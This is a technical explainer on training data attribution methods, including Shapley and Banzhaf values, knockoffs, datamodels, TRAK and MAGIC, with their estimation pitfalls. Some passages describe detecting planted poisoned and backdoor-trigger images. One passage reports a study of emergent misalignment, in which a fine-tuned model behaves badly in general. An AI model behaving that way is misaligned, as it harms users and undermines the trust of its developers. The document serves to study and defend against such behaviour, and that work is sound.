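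Results for different test images are not independent checks. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* notes that their errors are correlated because the same training run is used for all the queries. If an example looks helpful for one photograph by chance, it may well look helpful for similar photographs too.

### What the checks can miss

All the checks that use results depend on the subsets that the researcher drew. Suppose a researcher estimates the Shapley value of one example in a dataset of 24 by drawing 10,000 pairs from the Banzhaf distribution. The chance that at least one of the pairs includes the empty set is 10,000/2²³, or about 0.1%, yet the empty set carries 1/24 of the Shapley weight.

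Now suppose the example adds 0.24 to the empty set and 0.01 to every other subset. Its Shapley value is about 0.0196. If the empty set is never drawn and there is no training noise, a self-normalised estimate will be exactly 0.01, about half the true value. Its standard error will be zero, and the two halves will agree exactly.

The effective sample size doesn't reveal the problem either. In about half of such runs, every subset drawn has between 3 and 20 examples. The effective sample size is then roughly 270, and no draw has more than about 3% of the total weight. But the true mean squared weight is about 30,500, so the 10,000 pairs are worth less than one direct draw.

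The average weight indicates a problem here. It would be about 0.75 instead of 1, because the six missing sizes account for a quarter of the Shapley weight. If only the empty set were missing, the average would be about 0.96, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation around 1.

The remedy is to calculate the expected number of draws for each size before any training, by multiplying the number of pairs by r_s, and to compare it with m_s. Here, the expected number for the empty set is 0.001. Drawing the sizes equally often would raise it to about 417.

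### Knockoffs

Even a well-behaved estimate produces false positives when a researcher tests thousands of examples. If 50,000 examples have no effect and the researcher flags every estimate more than two standard errors above zero, about 1,140 will exceed that threshold by chance. These false positives would far outnumber 50 examples that do have an effect.

Lin and colleagues control this with knockoffs, a statistical method that gives every real example a fake counterpart:

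1. For each model, draw a fake presence or absence for every example, using the same inclusion rate t as for the real ones. The fakes have no effect on training.
2. Fit one LASSO regression to the real and fake columns together, with extra columns to record which rate each model used.
3. For each example, calculate W = (real coefficient, or 0 if negative) − (fake coefficient, or 0 if negative).
4. Choose the smallest threshold τ at which the number of examples with W ≤ −τ, divided by the number with W ≥ τ, is at most q, the acceptable share of false discoveries.
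5. Select the examples with W of at least τ.

For an example with no effect, the real and fake columns are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative results therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. If 40 examples have W ≥ 0.02 and three have W ≤ −0.02, about three of the 40 (7.5%) are probably false, which would be acceptable at q = 0.1.

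Knockoffs are often hard to construct because they must reproduce the correlations in the real data. Here the researcher chose how to draw the subsets, and so knows the correct distribution exactly.

The guarantee is slightly weaker than a limit on the expected share of false discoveries. It limits the expected value of

false selections/(all selections + 1/q)

to q. With q = 0.1, the extra 10 in the denominator hardly matters if the method selects 200 examples. If it selects five and all are false, the ratio is only 0.33, so short lists need more caution. The guarantee also assumes that a neutral example has no effect on the score, given the other examples and t. An example that helps in some subsets and does equal harm in others has an AME of zero but doesn't meet this condition.

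Lin and colleagues tested the method on images and product reviews with planted poisoned examples. On average, 95% to 100% of the examples it selected were poisoned, counting only the cases where it selected anything. It found between 54% and 100% of the poisoned examples. The 54% was for CIFAR-10 with 50 poisoned images, when they trained each model from scratch. It found 87% when they used more models and fine-tuned each from the main model, which takes less computation.

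An example's absence from the list is therefore weak evidence that the example had no effect. Knockoffs limit false discoveries but not missed ones, and they can't detect an effect that appears only outside the sampled subsets.

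## Reading the values as explanations of a model

A well-estimated value supports a causal claim, because training on random subsets works like a randomised experiment, as Lin and colleagues argued. But the claim is only about the average change in U from adding i, across models trained with this procedure on subsets drawn from this distribution.

### The average model and the model in use

People who ask for an explanation usually have one model in mind, such as the one that misread a photograph. That model was trained on all the data, whereas a model sampled at t = 1/2 was trained on about half of it. The values are averages over sampled models, so they don't necessarily show how an example affected that particular model. Similarly, the average result of a drug trial doesn't show whether the drug cured a particular patient, especially one who would not have qualified for the trial.

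A1's Banzhaf value is 0.15 in the four-example game, so models trained on random halves of the data score 0.15 higher on average when the half includes A1. But the model trained on all four examples scores 0.8, and retraining it without A1 gives the same score.

The random seed also separates the average from the particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, split the mean squared error of any prediction made from the training data into two parts:

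error = (prediction − average result over runs)² + variance of the result between runs.

A better attribution method can reduce only the squared difference. Suppose a model is trained many times on the same data, and its loss on a photograph is 0.2 in half of the runs and 1.0 in the other half. The best prediction from the data alone is 0.6, which is off by 0.4 in every run.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) makes the related objection that Shapley values computed by retraining are the same for every model that a training procedure could produce from the data. Even exact Shapley values would describe averages over subsets and runs, so Quirke and colleagues go too far when they write that computing them could in principle solve data attribution exactly.

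Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the starting weights, the order of the data and every other random choice. The trained model then depends only on the training data, so the question of how this model would have behaved without example i has an exact answer. They call this single-model attribution. Averaging the effect of removing i over many seeds gives the average effect again, but that average does not determine the effect for any one seed.

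### Shared influence and the effect of a group

Adding up the values of several examples doesn't generally give the effect of removing them together. The table compares the two for the four-example game.

| Removed from the full set | Actual fall in U | Sum of leave-one-out values | Sum of Banzhaf values | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| A1 and A2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
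| A1, A2 and A3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| A1 and C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.4 |

The Shapley values divide the duplicates' joint contribution of 0.6 equally, so their sum correctly predicts the effect of removing all three, but summing the values of the removed copies gives the wrong answer when one copy remains. Even the sum for all three is correct only because the duplicates do not interact with C, since efficiency guarantees the total only for the whole dataset.

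The direction of the error depends on whether examples are added or removed. Each duplicate adds 0.6 to an empty dataset, which suggests 1.8 for all three, but together they add only 0.6. For removal, the individual values underestimate the combined effect, as the leave-one-out column shows. With complementary examples, they overestimate it. If two examples add 0.6 only when both are present, each has a leave-one-out value of 0.6, but removing both loses only 0.6, not 1.2.

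Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for such overlaps to influence functions, which use derivatives to estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. Let δ be the estimated shift in the model's parameters when a group is removed, g the gradient of the loss of interest, and H the matrix of that loss's second derivatives. Then

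change in loss ≈ g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

The usual method keeps only g·δ, a sum of individual effects. The added term is a sum over pairs of examples, and a pair's contribution is positive when removing one example moves the model in a similar direction to removing the other, as measured by H. For a group of ten near-duplicates, g·δ is ten times as large as for one, while the added term is a hundred times as large.

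Heo and colleagues tested this on groups of similar examples, where existing estimates were known to fail. The correction raised the rank correlation with actual retraining in all six combinations of dataset and model they used, by as much as 0.67. They also used it to choose 5% of about 270,000 instruction examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The average score over seven tasks was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for selecting the examples with the highest individual influences. Selecting by individual influence was worse than selecting at random because the highest-ranked examples tended to resemble one another.

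The correction is limited because it still estimates δ by adding up individual shifts. If removing one duplicate barely moves the parameters, the method predicts that removing ten will move them only ten times as far, even if the model actually loses everything it learned from them.

Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, instead train models on random subsets and fit a function that can represent redundancy directly. The utility in the four-example game is

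U = 0.6 × [1 − (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)(1 − x₃)] + 0.2x_C,

with the same presence variables as a linear datamodel, which has no products of this kind. Multiplying out the brackets gives a separate term for every pair and for all three duplicates together, and with 20 duplicates there would be over a million terms. The product itself needs only one more factor per duplicate. A tensor network datamodel exploits this by fitting a small number of such products, or a chain of small matrices.

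Heidari and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on subsets of 24 groups of data. They designed the task to contain strong interactions. Each test question combined three relations, and several groups taught the same relation, so some groups were redundant and others complementary. With about 1,000 of the 16.8 million possible subsets, the chain version had 89% less prediction error than a linear datamodel. When they fine-tuned a model on factual associations, the share of variance explained on unseen subsets rose only from 58% to 67%. Interactions matter in both cases, but 24 groups are far fewer than the tens of thousands of individual examples in an ordinary dataset.

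### Planted poison and memorised images

The best early evidence that these values identify real causes comes from experiments in which the researchers planted the cause. The table gives the results of Lin and colleagues' knockoff tests by setting. Precision is the share of selected items that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned items that were selected.

| Poisoned items | How each model was trained | Models | Precision | Recall |
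|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 4,960 CIFAR-10 images | from scratch | about 980 | 96.1% | 100% |
| 10 of 3,578 contributors of handwriting | from scratch | about 1,900 | 100% | 78.9% |
| 50 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | from scratch | about 12,500 | 96.9% | 54.4% |
| 50 of 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | fine-tuned from the main model | about 18,700 | 97.5% | 87.1% |
| 20 of 49,970 CIFAR-10 images | from scratch | about 2,500 | 95.3% | 58.8% |
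| 20 of 49,970 CIFAR-10 images | fine-tuned from the main model | about 15,000 | 99.0% | 64.8% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned versions also used more models. With 20 poisoned images, fine-tuning six times as many models raised recall by only six percentage points.

A test with three simultaneous attacks is stronger evidence of causation. Each attack used its own trigger and 20 poisoned images. A method that only detected odd images could have found all 60 without matching each error to the attack that caused it. SCAn, an existing poison detector, put nearly all of them in one cluster, along with many clean images. The AME picked out the right attack for each error, with precision of 96% to 97% and recall between 66% and 90%.

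Lin and colleagues also looked at ordinary predictions on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Removing the training images that the method selected lowered the prediction's score much more than removing random images did.

Planted poison is still a favourable case, because a few examples have a large effect and the rest have almost none. Later researchers studied language models, using methods that don't require training thousands of models, such as the f-INE test on biased instructions. Quirke and colleagues describe a 2025 study of emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. The researchers used gradients to trace the bad behaviour to particular training data. Filtering out that data reduced the behaviour at least as much as filtering with WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text.

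Feldman and Zhang had used random subsets in 2020 to measure memorisation. They defined how far a model memorises image i as

(chance of labelling i correctly when i is in the training set) − (chance of labelling i correctly when it is not).

The memorisation value of a training example i is its value when U is accuracy on i itself. It was estimated as the mean accuracy on i of models trained with i, minus the mean for models trained without it. The estimates used 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of two smaller datasets, each trained on a random 70% of the data. About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation values of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing an equally large random set. The most memorised images included both unusual and mislabelled ones, so a high memorisation value does not show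 that an image is useful.

They then looked for memorised training images that raised accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those test images depended this strongly on only one training image. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because about 1,400 models contained any given training image and 600 lacked it, so the standard error was at most about 0.024, roughly a sixth of the 0.15 threshold.

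Feldman and Zhang suggest that with subsets of half the data, their measure would be close to the Shapley value. But their argument gives every subset the same probability, which is how the Banzhaf value weights them. With subsets of 70% of the data, the measure is close to a weighted Banzhaf value with t = 0.7.

They tried a shortcut, training the full network once on all the data and then retraining only its last layer on each subset. This took much less computation but completely failed to detect memorised images, because most of the memorisation was in the earlier layers, which had already been trained on every image. Fine-tuning from the main model carries a similar risk, though Lin and colleagues still found most of the poisoned examples that way.

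Ilyas and colleagues followed with datamodels two years later. They judged the results by using them to predict how models trained on new subsets would behave, and this became the standard test.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned this test into a number called the linear datamodeling score (LDS):

1. Draw new random subsets of the training data and train models on each. Park and colleagues used 100 random halves, with five models on each to average out training noise.
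2. Measure the behaviour of interest, such as the loss on one test image.
3. Predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the values of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the predictions with the order of the measurements.
5. Repeat for many test images and average the correlations.

Here is a small example with five subsets.

| Subset | Predicted | Measured | Predicted rank | Measured rank | Squared difference in rank |
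|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 9 | 0.70 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| R2 | 7 | 0.75 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R3 | 6 | 0.60 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| R4 | 4 | 0.50 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| R5 | 2 | 0.55 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4. With m subsets and no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4/(m(m² − 1)), which is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8 here.

The predictions in the table are about ten times too large, but the score does not depend on their scale. Such errors in scale also occur in practice. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two established methods before plotting them beside the measured losses.

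*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that if effects are additive, the ordinary correlation between predicted and true results over random subsets of a fixed size equals the correlation between the estimated and true values. An LDS of 0.4 therefore means roughly that the estimates explain 16% of the variation in the true values. The biggest influences may still rank near the top, but the rest of the ranking will be unreliable.

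The score is also little evidence of how well a method predicts the effect of removing a group. If each test subset leaves out a random 1% of the data, all three copies of a triplicated example will be left out in about one draw in a million. With random halves, this happens in one draw in eight, but with 20 copies it is again about one in a million. A method could therefore score almost perfectly and still be completely wrong about the effect of removing all the copies.

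The result also depends on the size of the test subsets. In the four-example game with subsets of two, the Banzhaf values rank the subsets correctly. The Shapley values predict 0.4 for all of them, so the correlation can't be calculated. The Shapley values aren't wrong, since they average over all sizes. Scores from tests that drop 1% of the data can't be compared with scores from tests that drop half of it.

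### Methods that avoid retraining on many subsets

Park and colleagues developed TRAK because datamodels predicted well but could require training tens of thousands of models. TRAK treats a trained network as approximately linear in its parameters, which turns the problem into logistic regression with gradients as the inputs. It compresses the gradients by random projection, applies a known formula for the leave-one-out effect in logistic regression, averages over several models, and sets small scores to zero. Park and colleagues trained these models on different random subsets, partly to handle duplicates better.

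TRAK estimates the average effect on newly trained models. In 2023 it predicted about as well as datamodels while using over 100 times less computation, but its predictions were still not very accurate. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) measured a peak LDS of about 0.21 for TRAK on ImageNet in *Small-to-Large Generalization*.

In-run Data Shapley, the method in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, measures how much each example contributed during one actual training run. At each step, the model updates its parameters using a small batch of examples. The method treats the step as a game in which U of a subset of the batch is the change in validation loss if the update had used only that subset. It calculates each example's Shapley value for the step and adds these values over the run.

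Each training step is small enough that an example's value for that step can be approximated simply. To first order, the value is proportional to the dot product of the example's gradient and the validation gradient, so an example gets credit for moving the model in a direction that reduces validation loss. A second-order approximation also includes the example's interactions with the rest of its batch, which divides credit among similar examples in the same batch but not among copies in different batches.

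The values add up to the total change in loss over the run, apart from approximation error. They do not predict how retraining without an example would change the model. The calculation evaluates each step at the parameters the real run had reached, so it leaves out how removing an example early would have changed all the later steps.

The paper tests the method on GPT2-small and the Pile, a large text collection. About 16% of the text had negative second-order values, and a new model trained without it needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. This shows that the negative values were useful as a group for filtering, not that each one was accurate. The first-order version takes almost no extra time. However, users must choose the validation data before training or save checkpoints, and the calculation uses plain gradient descent instead of Adam, the optimiser used to train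 most language models.

MAGIC instead measures how the result for one model would change if example i had counted slightly less in training. Every example normally has a weight of 1 in the loss. MAGIC calculates the exact derivative of the final result with respect to each weight by working backwards through every training step. It then predicts the effect of removing an example by assuming that the result changes linearly as the weight falls from 1 to 0.

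This is very accurate for small removals. When Ilyas and Engstrom dropped random sets of 1% of the data, the LDS was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a language model. Existing methods scored 0.25 on the classifier and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. The comparison puts TRAK at a disadvantage, because the retrained models all shared one seed and TRAK is meant to estimate the average over seeds.

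Quirke and colleagues reproduced the result with their own code. They fine-tuned GPT-2 400 times and measured an LDS of 0.983 for MAGIC. SOURCE, which approximates the same backward calculation from a few checkpoints, scored 0.387, and EK-FAC, an influence-function method, scored 0.257.

The straight-line assumption becomes less accurate as more data is removed. In Chen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the LDS fell from 0.91 with 1% removed to 0.78 with 5% removed. MAGIC also has much the same problem with duplicates as leave-one-out values. If slightly reducing A1's weight changes nothing because A2 and A3 remain, all three derivatives are zero, and so is the predicted effect of removing all three.

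Training must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights have predictable effects. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth, and adapting them can be difficult. It often helps to run a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but the method then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps.

Explaining one prediction with MAGIC takes about three to five times as much computation as training the model, so explaining 500 predictions separately would take as much computation as 1,500 to 2,500 trainings. Chen and colleagues reduce this by using the fact that one backward pass, or replay, can measure any weighted mixture of predictions. They measure 50 or 100 mixtures and estimate each prediction's list of influences from the combination of measurements that fits it best. Each replay also needs an additional forward pass.

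MAGE and SPELL are two ways of choosing the mixtures. MAGE minimises the total squared error over all the influences, which favours predictions with large influences, while SPELL gives every prediction equal importance. The table shows the LDS for 500 predictions with 1% of the data removed.

| Method | Replays | CIFAR-10 classifier | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 predictions measured separately | 50 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
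| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |

SPELL reaches about half of MAGIC's score with a fifth of the replays. That may be enough for a rough survey of many predictions, but running MAGIC on each prediction is better when there are only a few to explain. Explaining the total loss over a test set takes only one replay, because the total is itself a mixture.

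None of these methods estimates a semivalue of the final model's behaviour over random subsets. They are meant for different questions, so if their results disagree with a Banzhaf or Shapley value, neither is necessarily wrong.

### Large language models

In the in-run Shapley experiments, training GPT2-small on the Pile took about four days on one A100 GPU. A thousand such runs would take about 11 years on the same hardware. GPT2-small is tiny by current standards, so thousands of pretraining runs of a large model are infeasible.

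The effect of one document may also be too small to measure. Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, argue that removing one example from billions is unlikely to change a model in any statistically significant way, so its individual effect may be ill-defined. This is plausible for broad measures such as average loss, but less convincing for narrow ones, because Feldman and Zhang found over a thousand test images whose classification depended strongly on a single training image out of more than a million.

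Studying a smaller model is one way to reduce the compute needed. Khaddaj and colleagues trained language models of different sizes on ten data mixtures and compared their losses on six test sets. A model with 57 million parameters generally ranked the mixtures much as a 760-million-parameter model did, with 175 times less training compute. The rankings could agree even when the small model's answers were no better than guessing, because its loss still changed with the training data. With 370 times less compute, the agreement was noticeably weaker on SQuAD and TriviaQA, two question-answering sets.

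They also tested whether small image classifiers could supply TRAK values for large ones. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, even when the small model was 1,000 times smaller. The drop was small partly because the original values were already weak predictors. A more accurate method might reveal larger differences between small and large models. The language-model evidence is stronger, but it concerns whole data mixtures, and 760 million parameters is still far below the scale of leading models.

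Another option is to value groups of examples, such as those from one website or contributor, instead of single examples. Ley and colleagues point out that leave-one-out values for k groups require k + 1 trainings instead of n + 1. They also adapted several gradient methods to groups, which made them up to 50 times faster with some loss of accuracy.

Lin and colleagues combined the two levels. They divided 300,000 Amazon reviewers into 300 groups, sampled groups first and then reviewers within them, and looked for poisoned reviewers only in the groups that appeared responsible. With 1,500 models, precision was close to 100% and recall was 60%. The version without groups had not detected anything with that many models.

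Grouping can also remove redundancy. If A1, A2 and A3 form one group and C another, the duplicates add 0.6 and C adds 0.2 under every semivalue, so the choice of target distribution no longer matters. But the values depend on how the examples are grouped. Suppose one supplier owns A1 and A2 and another owns A3 and C. Their Shapley values are 0.3 and 0.5. If the first supplier registers A1 and A2 under separate names, each gets 0.2, so its total rises to 0.4 even though the data are the same. Anyone using group values for payment needs to fix the groups in advance and check who owns each one.

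Individual explanations are more practical for fine-tuning, which is short enough to repeat. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens (words or parts of words), mostly related to biosecurity, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most improved its score on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. This directly confirms that the selected tokens mattered as a group, but it can't show what the model had already learned in pretraining.

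MAGIC and SOURCE need checkpoints from the training run, which developers of open-weight models often don't release. Influence functions can work with only the final model and the training data. Quirke and colleagues provide a set of synthetic facts for checking attributions when a model is too expensive to retrain. They measure how often a method retrieves the training items that logically imply an answer. A high retrieval rate is weaker evidence than a removal experiment, because a document can imply an answer without being the reason the model gives it.
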